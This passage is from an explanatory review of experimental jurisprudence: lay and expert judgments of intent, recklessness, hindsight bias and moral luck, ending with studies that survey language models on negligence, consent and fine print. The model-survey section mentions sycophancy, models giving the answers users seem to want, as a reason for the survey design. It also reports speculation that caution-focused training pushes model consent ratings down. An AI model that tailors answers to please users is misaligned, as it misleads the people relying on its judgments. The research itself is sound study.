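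The 23% figure is more puzzling. This half of the result would not come up in court, where no one is charged with helping, but it shows that people do not call a side effect intentional just because it was foreseen. If they also consider how bad the outcome is, evidence of how much harm a defendant did may help convince jurors that he intended it. Güver and Kneer point out that this threatens criminal law's basic division between the guilty act and the guilty mind, which must be proved separately. Professional judges show similar effects.

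The results of a later experiment conflict more sharply with the law. *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2012 study by Pam Mueller, Lawrence Solan and John Darley in which an employer sends a workman to do an emergency repair and the workman is electrocuted. The researchers varied how likely the employer thought electrocution was, from 3% to 100%. Even at 3%, 35% of participants in the reckless version said that the employer had acted intentionally. A 3% risk is far below what either the Code's definition of knowledge or the English direction on virtual certainty requires.

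### Why would a side effect seem intentional?

Knobe thinks that moral judgment is part of how the concept of intentional action works. In his view, people first judge that harming the environment is bad, and this affects whether they regard the harm as intentional. If he is right, they are using the word "intentionally" correctly, and philosophers who assumed that it simply describes a state of mind were wrong.

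Others think that the concept of intentional action is purely descriptive, and that blame distorts how people use it. Knobe's participants did blame the chairman heavily for causing harm, and gave him little praise for helping. The philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer argues that if moral judgments affect what people call intentional, defendants accused of serious crimes may not get an impartial assessment of their mental state.

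A third explanation, from Fred Adams and Annie Steadman, is that saying "he didn't intentionally harm the environment" sounds like an excuse. Participants who think the chairman has no excuse may therefore answer "yes", even if they don't believe that he intended the harm.

An example from the philosopher Edouard Machery is hard for all three to explain. A thirsty man orders the largest smoothie in the shop. The cashier tells him that the price has gone up by a dollar, and he says that he doesn't care and just wants the smoothie. Nearly everyone said that he paid the extra dollar intentionally. In another version, the cashier tells him that the drink comes in a special cup, and he says that he doesn't care about the cup. Fewer than half said that he got the cup intentionally. There is nobody to blame and nothing to excuse, and paying a dollar is not immoral. Machery suggests that people see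 the dollar as a cost that the man accepts to get what he wants, and that they see the environmental harm in the same way.

This is good evidence that people can show the asymmetry without making a moral judgment, but it does not rule out that blame also has an influence when someone has died. The case of the employer with the 3% risk is hard to explain as one of knowingly accepting a harm, since he probably expected no harm to occur.

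What a judge could do depends on which explanation is right. If blame or wording misleads jurors, they may share the law's concept but misapply it, and a careful explanation might help. But if evaluating the outcome is part of what "intentionally" means, jurors who follow an instruction to use the ordinary meaning will judge as Knobe's participants did.

### Do people punish as the Code assumes?

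Shen and colleagues tested the Code more directly, by stating John's mental state and asking how much he deserved to be punished. They wrote 30 three-sentence stories, with harms ranging from coffee spilt on junk mail to the deaths of two skiers in an avalanche. Each story had five versions, one for each of the Code's mental states and one in which John was blameless. Only the middle sentence differed between versions. Nine criminal law professors classified all 150 versions and chose the intended category 84% of the time.

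In the first experiment, 196 Americans each read one version of every story and rated how much John should be punished, from 0 to 9. They had no definitions, but their ratings mostly followed the Code's order. They punished purposeful harm most and blameless harm least, and negligent harm ranked just above blameless harm.

Knowing and reckless harm fell in between, and participants hardly distinguished the two. The ratings differed significantly in only six of the 30 stories, and in one of those six the reckless John got the harsher punishment. Giving other participants the legal definitions, either once or throughout, did not help them tell the two apart.

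These participants might have noticed the difference but thought it unimportant, or they might not have noticed it. So the researchers gave another 201 people the definitions and asked them to choose the one that fitted each story. Someone guessing at random would have been right 20% of the time.

| Intended mental state | Chose purposeful | Chose knowing | Chose reckless | Chose negligent | Chose blameless |
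|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | **78%** | 14% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Knowing | 9% | **50%** | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Reckless | 5% | 42% | **40%** | 12% | 1% |
| Negligent | 2% | 5% | 31% | **48%** | 15% |
| Blameless | 0% | 1% | 3% | 8% | **88%** |

People labelled the reckless stories "knowing" slightly more often than "reckless". They also labelled almost a third of the negligent stories "reckless", although a negligent person is by definition unaware of the risk.

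The wording of the stories probably explains some of this. In one reckless version, John "realizes it is very likely" that harm will occur "but decides to act anyway", and in another he "simply doesn't care". "Very likely" is far above one in six and fairly close to practically certain. The knowing versions mentioned no such choice or indifference, so John may also have seemed more callous in the reckless versions.

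### Clearer wording helped with sorting but not with punishment

In 2014 Ginther and colleagues tried to fix these problems. They first changed only the definitions, for example by defining a reckless person as someone who is "aware of a substantial risk" of causing the result, instead of someone who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustified risk." Correct answers rose from 40% to 47% for reckless stories and from 48% to 63% for negligent ones, but barely changed for knowing ones (50% to 53%). For blameless stories they fell from 88% to 78%.

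A separate group rated punishments using the new definitions. Their mean ratings were 5.7 for purposeful harm, 4.9 for knowing, 4.8 for reckless, 3.4 for negligent and 1.4 for blameless. The 0.1 gap between knowing and reckless harm was much smaller than the others and was not statistically significant.

The researchers then rewrote the reckless versions of nine stories, removing the remarks about John's choice and lowering some of the risks. When "realizes it is very likely" became "realizes there is some risk", correct answers rose from 42% to 70%. Overall, 59% of answers to the reckless stories were now correct. When a separate group of 197 people rated punishments for the same stories, the gap in punishment between knowing and reckless harm did not grow. Ginther and colleagues conclude that laypeople can distinguish the two mental states under the right conditions, but typically do not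 see one as morally worse.

The second half of that conclusion is less certain. Each person in these experiments either sorted stories or assigned punishments, so nobody who punished had shown that they could tell the categories apart. However, Shen and colleagues had 150 people do both. Those who sorted at least 75% of their stories correctly did not punish knowing harm significantly more, though they can't have been a large group.

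By contrast, in the studies behind their 1995 book, Robinson and Darley found that participants assigned more liability for knowing than for reckless harm in every offence tested. But the participants read all the versions of a case together, which made the differences obvious. People may think knowing harm is worse when they compare it with reckless harm, but give the difference little weight when they judge a single case.

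In every story, whatever John had risked then happened. Hindsight may also have made those risks seem greater, as it did in the strawberry farm study, and so made a reckless John look more like a knowing one.

### Crimes that depend on knowing a fact

The crimes discussed so far depend on a result, such as an injury or a death. Many others depend on a circumstance, such as whether a car is stolen or a customer is under age. Jones, Montague and Yaffe (2020), in *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain*, give the example of a man who emails his neighbour to ask to borrow the neighbour's car. If he reads the neighbour's refusal and takes the car anyway, he knows he does not have permission. If he takes it without checking for a reply, thinking there is about an even chance that the neighbour has agreed, he is reckless.

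For most crimes of this kind, a person who was only reckless is not guilty of any offence, even a lesser one. Someone who transports hazardous waste without a permit generally commits a crime only if he knows that the waste is hazardous. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey which found that 48 of the 50 states treated possession of illegal drugs as a crime only if the person knew he had them.

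In six experiments, they tested how laypeople handle such cases. This time the stories gave evidence from which readers could infer what John was thinking, as a trial would, instead of stating it. With little or no training, participants applied the Code's categories largely as its drafters intended. They did better than participants in the earlier studies, perhaps because it is easier to tell whether someone knew an existing fact than how certain he was of a future harm.

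But participants tended to think that recklessness was enough for criminal punishment where legislatures and courts usually require knowledge. Some of the experiments tested the effect of instructions, and Ginther and colleagues describe the "puzzling impotency" of the instruction about knowledge. This disagreement with the law is more serious than the one over punishment ratings because it affects who is found guilty. A juror who thinks this way might convict a driver who suspected, but did not know, that there were drugs in his car.

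Jones and colleagues tested whether the distinction corresponds to a real psychological difference. People in a brain scanner decided whether to carry a briefcase across an imaginary border for money. Sometimes they were certain that it contained contraband, and sometimes they knew only that it might. A machine-learning algorithm could distinguish the two states from brain activity, although the result depended on the order in which people received the information.

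This is some evidence that lawyers did not simply invent the distinction. It has no bearing on whether someone who acts knowingly deserves more punishment. The participants were also risking a smaller payment rather than anyone's life.

### Should the law explain the distinction better or drop it?

The distinction between knowing and reckless harm matters most in homicide. Under the 2010 Colorado statutes that Shen and colleagues describe, a knowing killing was second-degree murder, with a mandatory prison sentence of 16 to 48 years. A reckless killing was manslaughter, with a normal range of two to six years, and the judge could give probation instead. In almost every state, the defendant can ask the judge to tell the jury about lesser offences that the evidence supports, so jurors in a murder trial often have to choose between the two. In the two stories in which John killed someone, participants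 classified the knowing and reckless versions correctly only about half the time.

In most states, a reckless killing that shows extreme indifference to human life counts as murder. But Morris Hoffman, a Denver judge and one of the researchers, writes that Colorado juries rarely hear about this rule.

Shen and colleagues suggest clearer instructions. A judge could define knowledge as being willing to cause a harm, without desiring it, in order to achieve something else. This would emphasize that the harm is a side effect, but jurors might then misclassify a hired killer, who wants the money and may not care whether his victim dies. The judge could also describe a reckless person's risk as "evident" instead of "substantial", but this would make recklessness harder to distinguish from negligence.

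The 2014 experiments give only modest support to this remedy. New definitions, which a court could adopt, raised the rate of correct answers for reckless stories by seven percentage points. Reaching 59% also required rewriting the stories, partly by making the risks smaller, and a judge cannot change how likely the defendant thought it was that someone would die. Better instructions would also do nothing about jurors who understand the distinction and reject it.

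The alternative is to merge the knowing and reckless categories, at least for homicide. Shen and colleagues argue that if jurors can't tell them apart, people who did much the same thing will get very different sentences. In the original sorting experiment, 80% of answers to knowing stories and 82% of answers to reckless ones were either "knowing" or "reckless", so a merged category would have eliminated most of the errors. However, 36% of answers to negligent stories were also "knowing" or "reckless", or 25% under the revised definitions. Some negligent people would still end up in the wrong category, and the mistake could lead to a much harsher sentence than it does now.

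Shen and colleagues also give reasons for keeping the distinction. It allows a divided jury to compromise, and jurors who hear about recklessness may be less willing to convict someone who was merely negligent. Legislators may have good grounds for treating a near-certain death as worse than a possible one, even if survey participants disagree. A legislature that merged the categories would have to choose a sentence for the combined category. Participants' ratings suggest that people would punish knowing and reckless killers alike, but they don't show whether both should get the 16 to 48 years for murder or the two to six for manslaughter.

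## Do legal experts answer differently, and are the lay answers mistakes?

In France, professional judges decide nearly all criminal trials. If legal training stopped outcomes from influencing judgments of intent, that influence would mainly be a problem for countries with juries. In *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017) tested whether training has this effect, using French judges with 16 to 17 years' experience on average.

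In their first experiment, 36 judges read both versions of the story about the chairman. Of these, 86% said that he harmed the environment intentionally and 11% that he helped it intentionally, a wider gap than among Knobe's lay participants. Even after reading both versions, 78% of the judges gave different answers to the two. The same researchers found a smaller gap among 59 French lawyers (59% against 21%).

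Like the lay answers, these answers do not clearly conflict with the law. German law, for example, also has forms of intent that cover someone who foresees a harm without wanting it.

The second experiment was a more direct challenge because it compared a bad outcome with a worse one. Another 32 judges each read one version of a story about a mayor who builds a highway and doesn't care about the environment. In the milder version, the construction disturbs some animals, but everything later goes back to normal. In the worse version, the animals die and things do not go back to normal. The judges' mean agreement that the mayor intentionally harmed the environment was 3.33 out of 7 for the milder outcome and 5.18 for the worse one.

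Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde think this severity effect is harder to defend than the original asymmetry. One can reasonably hold that foreseeing a harm is enough to make it intentional, but it is much stranger to hold that whether someone broke a vase intentionally depends on the vase's value. A legal system that adopted the second view would have to decide how much harm each guilty state of mind requires.

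### Was the milder outcome a harm at all?

Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues (2020), in *Not as Bad as Painted*, proposed a simpler explanation. Some judges may have thought that briefly disturbing a few animals did not harm the environment. If so, they could not say the mayor had harmed it intentionally, and the experiment had compared a case with harm to one without.

To recruit enough people, the experiments tested German law students in at least their third semester instead of judges. Introductory criminal law lectures in Germany teach that a defendant's state of mind is a separate question from the outcome. The first experiment repeated the highway story, and the second used four new stories in which even the milder outcome was clearly harmful. In one, a doctor decides to test a drug, and patients lose either 10% or all of their hearing as a result.

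| Participants | Story | Mean, milder outcome | Mean, worse outcome | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 French judges | Highway | 3.33 | 5.18 | 1.06 |
| 80 German law students | Highway | 4.20 | 4.95 | 0.40 |
| 80 German laypeople | Highway | 4.48 | 6.00 | 0.98 |
| 194 German law students | Four new stories | | | Not significant |
| 200 German laypeople | Four new stories | | | Not significant |

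The law students' gap on the highway story was borderline (p = .078 on a two-tailed test). In a follow-up question shown only to people who had given low ratings, five of the 41 students who read the milder version said they had disagreed because the environment was not harmed at all. Without them, the gap shrank to 0.25 standard deviations and was no longer close to significant. This reanalysis is weak evidence, however, because all five had given low ratings and were in the milder group, so leaving them out was bound to narrow the gap. Only one layperson gave this reason, and the gap among laypeople remained large without that person.

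The new stories are a better test. Judging from the test statistics, any gap was smaller than about half a standard deviation in both groups, well below the gaps among judges and laypeople on the highway story. But participants saw little difference between the two outcomes. On a 7-point scale, the law students rated the worse harms only 0.3 points higher than the milder ones, and the laypeople 0.4 points higher. In *How Much Harm Does It Take* (2025), Prochownik and colleagues widened this difference and still found no severity effect in legal experts or laypeople.

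The findings are compatible if both groups are much more likely to call a foreseen side effect intentional when they see it as a real harm, but the severity of a clear harm makes little further difference. This would explain the judges' answers about both the chairman and the mayor. It is still a conjecture about the judges, because nobody asked them whether they considered the milder outcome a harm.

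Experts may still understand intent differently from laypeople, and according to a 2024 study by Tobia, they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites that study and the 2025 study as challenges to Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde's conclusion. The two studies are consistent, since two groups can have different standards for what counts as intent even if neither changes its standard when the harm is worse.

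Legal experts can be influenced by irrelevant information even when the severity of the harm does not affect their judgments. Strohmaier and Kneer, in *Are Bad People More Culpable*, ran five experiments with 1,446 participants on company directors whose decisions had a harmful side effect. Participants judged morally bad directors to have acted more intentionally, knowingly and recklessly than good ones, and legal professionals showed the same effects as laypeople. The severity of the harm had only limited and inconsistent effects.

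*The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (2020) compared 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 other people. The judges and attorneys were less biased about accidental harm but overestimated the damage from intentional harm about as much as the others.

Legal training seems to matter more where a legal rule applies directly to the question, as with fine print. Lewis gives another example. A man joins a research study, has an accident that changes his moral character, and then asks the researchers to destroy his data. Laypeople tended to deny him the right to have it destroyed if he had become a worse person, while lawyers were more likely to protect that right.

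### How can one separate a concept from a mistake in using it?

A factor that influences people's judgments may be part of their concept, or it may distort how they apply that concept. Kneer (2022) notes in *Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus* that courts need a different remedy for each.

One way to test whether a feature's influence on people's answers is a mistake is to show them both versions of a case, so they can see that only that feature differs. If they think the feature is relevant, they should still give different answers. If they give the same answer, the feature's influence on people who saw only one version looks like a mistake.

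Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, applied this test to the strawberry farm, asking about the owner's state of mind, blame and punishment as well as the probability of a flood. They also tried three ways of correcting hindsight bias, two of which are in the table. Some participants estimated the probability before learning the outcome, and others read that an expert witness had put it at 5%. The table gives the gap between the flood and no-flood endings in standard deviations, with "n.s." for gaps that were not statistically significant.

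| Question about the owner | Read one ending (169 people) | Read both endings (84) | Estimated risk first (175) | Expert said 5% (169) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely was a flood, objectively? | 0.66 | n.s. | 0.57 | 0.10 (n.s.) |
| Did she have good reasons to expect no flood? | 0.78 | Small | 0.49 | 0.25 (n.s.) |
| Was she aware of a substantial risk? | 0.33 | Small | 0.12 (n.s.) | 0.03 (n.s.) |
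| Should she have been aware of one? | 0.61 | Small | 0.46 | 0.28 (n.s.) |
| How blameworthy is she? | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| How much punishment does she deserve? | 1.18 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

When people read both endings, the gap in objective probability was no longer significant, but the other gaps only shrank. Kneer and Skoczeń also counted how many participants treated the two owners alike. About 80% gave the two owners probabilities within five percentage points of each other, and about 80% gave identical answers on whether each owner was, or should have been, aware of the risk, but only 49% chose the same punishment for both. A second set of experiments, about a driver who speeds through an intersection, produced a similar pattern.

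Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that most people do not consider the outcome relevant to probability or to the owner's state of mind, and that people who read only one ending make a mistake when they let it influence these judgments. They think the outcome is part of the ordinary concept of punishment, but that people who see a single case probably give it too much weight.

Blame is harder to classify, because a majority blamed the two owners equally but the average ratings still differed moderately. Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, nonetheless group blame with punishment as a judgment that depends heavily on outcomes.

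### Does luck make someone more blameworthy?

Philosophers have a related puzzle about moral luck. Two people drive home equally drunk, and one hits a child. Many philosophers assume that we blame that driver more, although we also believe that people are responsible only for what they can control.

In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery (2019) tested whether people judge this way. In their story, a mother fills a bath, tells her two-year-old son to stand beside it, and leaves the room for five minutes to answer the phone. In one version she returns to find him drowned, and in the other he is still standing where she left him. Among 196 people who each read one version, the outcome affected judgments of wrongness, blame, permissibility and punishment. When 95 others read both, the vast majority judged the two mothers equally blameworthy and their actions equally wrong and permissible.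 Judgments of punishment again depended more on the outcome.

If these results are right, most people who compare the cases do not have the intuition that creates the puzzle. Similarly, when people were asked about the principle directly in four surveys that Kneer and Machery cite, between 63% and 90% did not endorse the idea that luck should make a difference.

### What comparison cannot show

Comparing cases may also change people's answers by prompting them to be consistent. Kneer and Skoczeń mentioned both owners in every question to encourage comparison, and Kneer and Machery always presented the drowning first. Someone who reads about two identical decisions may guess the purpose of the study, or feel obliged to treat like cases alike, and repeat the first rating. That would show a commitment to consistency, which might have little to do with how the person applies the concept to a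 single case. The test can also fail to detect a bias, because, as Kneer and Skoczeń acknowledge, a stubborn one might survive the comparison.

Judgments of probability raise another problem, because a flood is some evidence that a flood was likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks the yearly risk is either 5% or 30% and finds the two equally plausible, so her best estimate is 17.5%. If she then learns that the river flooded, her estimate should rise to about 26% under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities. If she learns that the river stayed low, her estimate should fall to about 16%. Two careful readers who read different endings would therefore disagree without either making a mistake.

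A reader who sees both endings learns that one of two apparently identical farms flooded. This is the same evidence about each farm, so she should give both the same probability. The gap could therefore disappear in a side-by-side comparison even if nobody who read only one ending was biased. Nobes and colleagues (2023) likewise ask whether hindsight bias or more rational updating better explains outcome effects.

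Kneer and Machery have a good reply about negligence. Legal negligence depends on what risk a person should have recognized when she acted, so learning the outcome later doesn't justify calling her more negligent, even if it justifies revising one's estimate of the risk. The side-by-side results are therefore better evidence of a mistake about negligence than of a mistake about probability.

Reasonableness may differ from both. In three experiments, based on the *T.J. Hooper* case and a medical malpractice case, Kneer found that people judged decisions less reasonable when they turned out badly. He concludes that the ordinary concept of reasonableness is itself sensitive to outcomes and that hindsight bias does not explain the effect, which counts against treating it as a mere error about probability. If so, a juror might ignore the outcome when asked whether a defendant should have known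 of a risk but consider it when asked whether the defendant acted reasonably, even though the law uses reasonableness to help decide what the defendant should have known.

By the same test, the difference between harming and helping looks like part of the judges' concept of intentional action, since most of them still treated the two differently after reading both versions of the chairman story. The severity effect can't be tested this way, because each judge read only one version of the highway story.

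### Can instructions or reflection help?

Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome did not reliably reduce the effect. The gaps in the table are a little smaller than for people who read one ending without estimating the risk first, but the differences could be due to chance. Kneer and Skoczeń's third method, describing both possible endings and then saying which one had happened, worked better. It cut the gap in punishment from 1.22 to 0.44 standard deviations and the gap in blame from 0.94 to 0.48, and the gaps in probability and state of mind were no longer significant.

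The expert's 5% estimate also removed the significant gaps in probability and state of mind. A court could use such an estimate when someone can calculate the risk, and some courts already hear this kind of testimony. Even with the estimate, over half of the participants still put the probability of a flood above 5%.

Telling jurors what the legal terms mean seems less promising. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde say that most studies find such instructions do little to help people distinguish guilty states of mind, which fits the modest gains from clearer definitions of knowledge and recklessness. More careful thinking may reduce the influence of outcomes on people's judgments. According to Kneer and Machery, a 2009 study by Gino and colleagues found that luck influenced people less when the researchers had primed them to think slowly and analytically. People answered alone in all of these experiments,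 so the results do not show whether jury discussion would weaken or strengthen the effects.

### How reliable are the studies?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody had estimated how often experimental jurisprudence studies replicate as of June 2025. The closest figure comes from Cova and colleagues (2021), who repeated 40 experimental philosophy studies published between 2003 and 2015. About 70% replicated, compared with between a third and a half in a well-known psychology project.

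This is encouraging, since the two fields use similar methods, but 40 studies are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. More researchers now also publish their data and register their analyses in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance result as a prediction. Kneer and Skoczeń did both, as did Prochownik and colleagues.

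A successful replication also does not show that the researchers have interpreted the result correctly. The highway story produced a large severity effect in German laypeople, as it had in French judges, but the effect did not appear with four other stories. Testing only the highway story on more people would not have revealed this. Using several stories is especially important when the conclusion is about a general concept such as intent.

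Another concern is that Kneer and Skoczeń and Kneer and Machery recruited participants online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people complete small tasks for pay. The platform's data quality has fallen sharply in recent years, and some researchers have moved to other sources. Kneer and Skoczeń excluded people who failed attention or comprehension checks, among other reasons, which removed 69 of the 238 participants in the experiment with the expert witness. Such checks catch careless answers, but the remaining sample may be more attentive than a typical jury.

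Using short stories also limits these studies, even when the participants are experts. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde did not ask their judges to answer as they would in court, and they acknowledge that judges might use a different concept of intent in court. In 2021, Spamann and colleagues ran a more realistic study. They had judges from seven countries spend 55 minutes on a simulated case and recorded which documents the judges used.

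Most participants in these studies are from Western countries, and the legal experts are an even narrower group. French judges and German law students come from legal systems that rely much less on juries than American courts do, so their answers are only indirect evidence about American or English judges. The asymmetry between harming and helping has appeared in several cultures, but the odd results from India in the cross-country study of reasonableness are a reason not to assume that every pattern holds across countries.

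## Do language models judge consent and reasonableness like laypeople or like lawyers?

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns to predict the next word in text that includes torts textbooks and online arguments about whose fault an accident was. Its judgments could therefore resemble a court's or a layperson's. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (revised February 2026), the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel tried to find out which by giving models three surveys that other researchers had given to people.

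### How to survey a language model

Asking a model to define "reasonable" would show little about how it judges cases, because it might just repeat the Hand formula. Showing it two versions of a case together can bias its answers, because models tend to give the answer the user seems to want (sycophancy), and changing only one detail strongly hints that the detail should matter.

Arbel avoids giving that hint by treating each session with a model as a separate participant. A program opens a session, shows the model one randomly chosen version of a vignette, records the rating and starts again. Chat apps may store earlier conversations, but when a developer connects to a model directly, every session starts from scratch, so the model can't adjust its answer to one version to fit its answer to the other. The café study used the same between-subjects design with people.

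He compared two kinds of prompt. A persona prompt told the model to answer as an invented person, such as Mary Alvarez, a married 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner with a high-school education who leans Democratic and has an IQ of 102. The default prompt gave the model no persona, so it answered as the usual helpful assistant.

Arbel counts a model as aligned with people if its ratings shift in the same direction as theirs when the case changes. He therefore does not have to decide whether a 6 from a model means the same as a 6 from a person. But the test is lenient, because ratings that shifted at random would shift in the same direction as people's half the time, and a model can pass even if its ratings are far from people's on the scale.

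He lists eight models, three from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Max) and five from American and European ones (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Medium and Grok-4-Fast). Most of these companies have since released newer models, so the results describe the systems of 2025. The negligence study used only seven of the eight, and the article gives the total judgments as "nearly 10,000" in one place and "over 10,000" in another. These slips don't affect the main results.

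The large number of judgments is less impressive than it sounds. A thousand sessions with one model give a precise estimate of how that model tends to answer, but they lack the variety of a thousand people with different histories.

### Custom and cost in negligence cases

The negligence study repeats Jaeger's first experiment, which varied how many companies would have taken a precaution and whether it cost less than the expected loss. Each of 99 personas judged all four lawsuits, as Jaeger's participants did, but judged each one in a fresh session. With seven models and two kinds of prompt, Arbel planned 5,544 judgments and could use 5,529 of them.

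| Who answered | Effect of a common precaution | Effect of a cheap precaution |
|---|---|---|
| People (Jaeger) | 4.98 | 1.11 (not significant) |
| Models with personas | 9.71 | 4.41 |
| Models with the default prompt | 8.50 | 6.75 |

The figures are changes in the negligence rating on Jaeger's 21-point scale. Like people, models with personas responded more to custom than to cost. Six of the seven did so individually, but Gemini 2.5 Pro responded more to cost. The effect of custom was about twice as large as in people, and the effect of cost about four times as large.

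Arbel offers two explanations for the cost effect. Models may have learned from legal and economic writing that cost should matter, or people may care about cost too and Jaeger's study was too small to detect it. The second explanation can't account for most of the gap, because the results of Jaeger's first experiment were consistent with a true effect of at most about 2.6 points, and those of his second with at most about 1 point.

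Results from the default prompt give some support to the first explanation. Without a persona, models responded to cost almost as much as to custom, which is closer to the textbook account of negligence. Instructions to answer as an ordinary person cut the cost effect by about a third. Arbel cannot rule out that personas merely add random noise, but noise alone would probably not raise the custom effect from 8.50 to 9.71 while lowering the cost effect. It seems more likely that models can produce both lay and expert patterns of judgment, and that the prompt affects the mixture.

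A model could have learned to put custom first from lawyers, so this ordering does not establish Arbel's claim that models learned from how people talk about carelessness. Arbel reasons that a model reciting doctrine would put cost first, but courts treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, standard jury instructions use the phrase "ordinary care", and in Martínez and Tobia's survey twice as many law professors favoured custom as favoured efficiency.

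### Consent: the same direction, but a different answer

Arbel's consent study used the story of Steve, who orders a toy solely to earn points towards a free trip. The salesperson lies either about the points (the material lie) or about what the product is (the essential lie). A program randomly assigned one of the lies to each of 202 personas, and all eight models answered as each persona, rating from 1 to 7 whether Steve consented and how much the lie mattered to him.

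| Rating (1–7) | People | Models with personas |
|---|---|---|
| Consent after the material lie | 4.72 | 2.42 |
| Consent after the essential lie | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Difference in consent | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| How much the material lie mattered | 6.31 | 6.41 |
| How much the essential lie mattered | 5.46 | 5.00 |
| Difference in how much it mattered | 0.85 | 1.40 |

Like people, the models rated the lie about points as mattering more to Steve, yet rated his consent higher after it. The difference in consent ratings was small but unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 0.19 to 0.50). Seven of the eight models showed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slight difference in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance.

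The levels of people's and models' consent ratings are very different. After the lie about points, people's mean rating was 4.72, above the scale's midpoint of 4, while the models' mean was 2.42. This gap of 2.30 points is more than twice the difference that the type of lie made to people's ratings. The models' mean rating for the man who received the toy he had ordered (2.42) was even lower than people's mean rating for the man who had been promised a bicycle and received a camera (3.68).

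If a mean rating above 4 counts as a yes, people on average judged that Steve consented when the salesperson lied about the points but not when he lied about the product. The models judged that Steve did not consent in either case. A researcher who had only the models' answers would correctly infer which lie people think undermines consent more, but would be wrong about whether people think Steve consented when the salesperson lied about the points.

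Models reproduced only one of the two ways in which Sommers's participants departed from the canonical view, which matters for Arbel's conclusion that models have internalized "a lay theory of consent". The participants thought that a good deal of consent survives a material lie, and that an essential lie does more damage even when it matters less to the victim. Models ranked the lies the same way, but their mean of 2.42 for how much consent survives is closer to the canonical view, under which a material lie defeats consent.

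The ranking is also weak evidence of lay influence. Arbel argues that a model repeating legal doctrine would have ranked the lies in the opposite order. That is true if the model applies the canonical formula, but the common law has also long distinguished fraud in the factum from fraud in the inducement, and Sommers observes that her participants' judgments roughly track that distinction. A model that had learned the distinction from criminal law textbooks would therefore rank the lies as laypeople do. Nobody gave this story to lawyers, so the models' ratings can't be compared directly with lawyers' ratings.

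The low ratings may have little to do with how either laypeople or lawyers judge consent. Arbel speculates that companies train models to be cautious about consent, which lowers the ratings. He describes the ratings as squeezed towards the middle of the scale, but means of 2.08 and 2.42 are near the bottom. The models weren't avoiding high numbers in general, since they gave the lie about points an average of 6.41 for how much it mattered. His suggestion could be tested by comparing the same model before and after it is trained to be a polite and careful assistant. If the caution comes from that training, the earlier version should give ratings closer to people's.

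The models' ratings were also near the bottom of the scale, which left less room for a difference. If models had rated consent 1.04 points lower after the essential lie, as people did, their mean would have been 1.38, which would require most answers to be 1. The low ratings may partly explain why the difference was only 0.35. Sommers's other two stories, about the medical class and the tattoo, would be a good further check because people showed a similar difference in all three.

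### Whose view of the fine print?

The third study tests the question most directly, because Furth-Matzkin and Sommers had given the case of the hidden $2.99 fee to both laypeople and legally trained people. The case has only one version, so Arbel compared the level of the models' ratings with the level of each group's ratings.

Arbel leaves unclear who was in the trained group in Furth-Matzkin and Sommers's study, but the study's 2019 draft helps clarify this. It describes 57 people recruited at Harvard and Yale law schools during alumni reunions in 2017, 61% of them still students. Arbel also mentions 92 court clerks, who may come from a later version.

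| Statement (agreement from 1 to 7) | Laypeople | Legally trained | Average model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court would probably make him pay | 5.65 | 4.35 | Close to laypeople |
| He consented to the fees | 4.77 | 3.51 | About midway |
| It is fair to make him pay | 3.26 | 2.79 | Closer to the legally trained |

The human means come from the 2019 draft. All eight models put the three statements in this order, with court enforcement highest and fairness lowest. Arbel treats this as a sign that models share the formalism of laypeople, who tend to think that whatever they signed is binding. But the legally trained group had the same order, so the order doesn't show which group the models resemble.

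Another of his checks has the same weakness. Of the 24 model averages (eight models on three statements), 23 were within one standard deviation of the lay mean. But laypeople disagreed so much, with standard deviations of 1.75 to 2.08 in the draft, that the legally trained group's means were also within one standard deviation of the lay mean on all three statements.

Arbel treats the three mean ratings for each model and each group as a point in space, then measures the straight-line distance from each model to each group. Five of the eight models were nearer to laypeople, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were nearer to the legally trained. If each model were equally likely to land on either side, five or more would be nearer to laypeople 36% of the time, so the split could easily be due to chance.

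The single distance also doesn't show where a model agrees with each group. A model could match laypeople exactly on the court's decision, fall halfway between the groups on consent and match the legally trained exactly on fairness. Its distance to laypeople would be √(0² + 0.63² + 0.47²), or about 0.79, and its distance to the legally trained would be √(1.30² + 0.63² + 0²), or about 1.44. It would count as lay, even though it matches each group on one statement, because the groups disagree most about what a court would do and that statement therefore affects the result most.

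It is also surprising that the models agreed with laypeople when predicting a court's decision. The other two statements call for a judgment about the customer, but this one calls for a prediction about the law, and legal training should help with that. If Furth-Matzkin and Sommers are right that laypeople are mistaken about such contracts, the models came closest to laypeople on this statement because they made the same mistake.

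Persona prompts moved the average model about 0.3 points closer to laypeople on each statement. The overall reduction in distance was only just significant (p = .049), and two of the eight models did not move closer.

### Twenty-five reasonable amounts

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, tested more models on more questions. They asked 26 models from six companies for the reasonable amount of 25 things, using Tobia's thirteen original questions and twelve new ones. Each model answered every question 20 times, without a persona. For comparison, the researchers recruited 500 people through the online platform Prolific. Roughly half estimated the reasonable amounts, and the rest estimated the ideal amounts. The researchers told both the models and the people estimating reasonable amounts to imagine judging "in a legal setting for a legal purpose".

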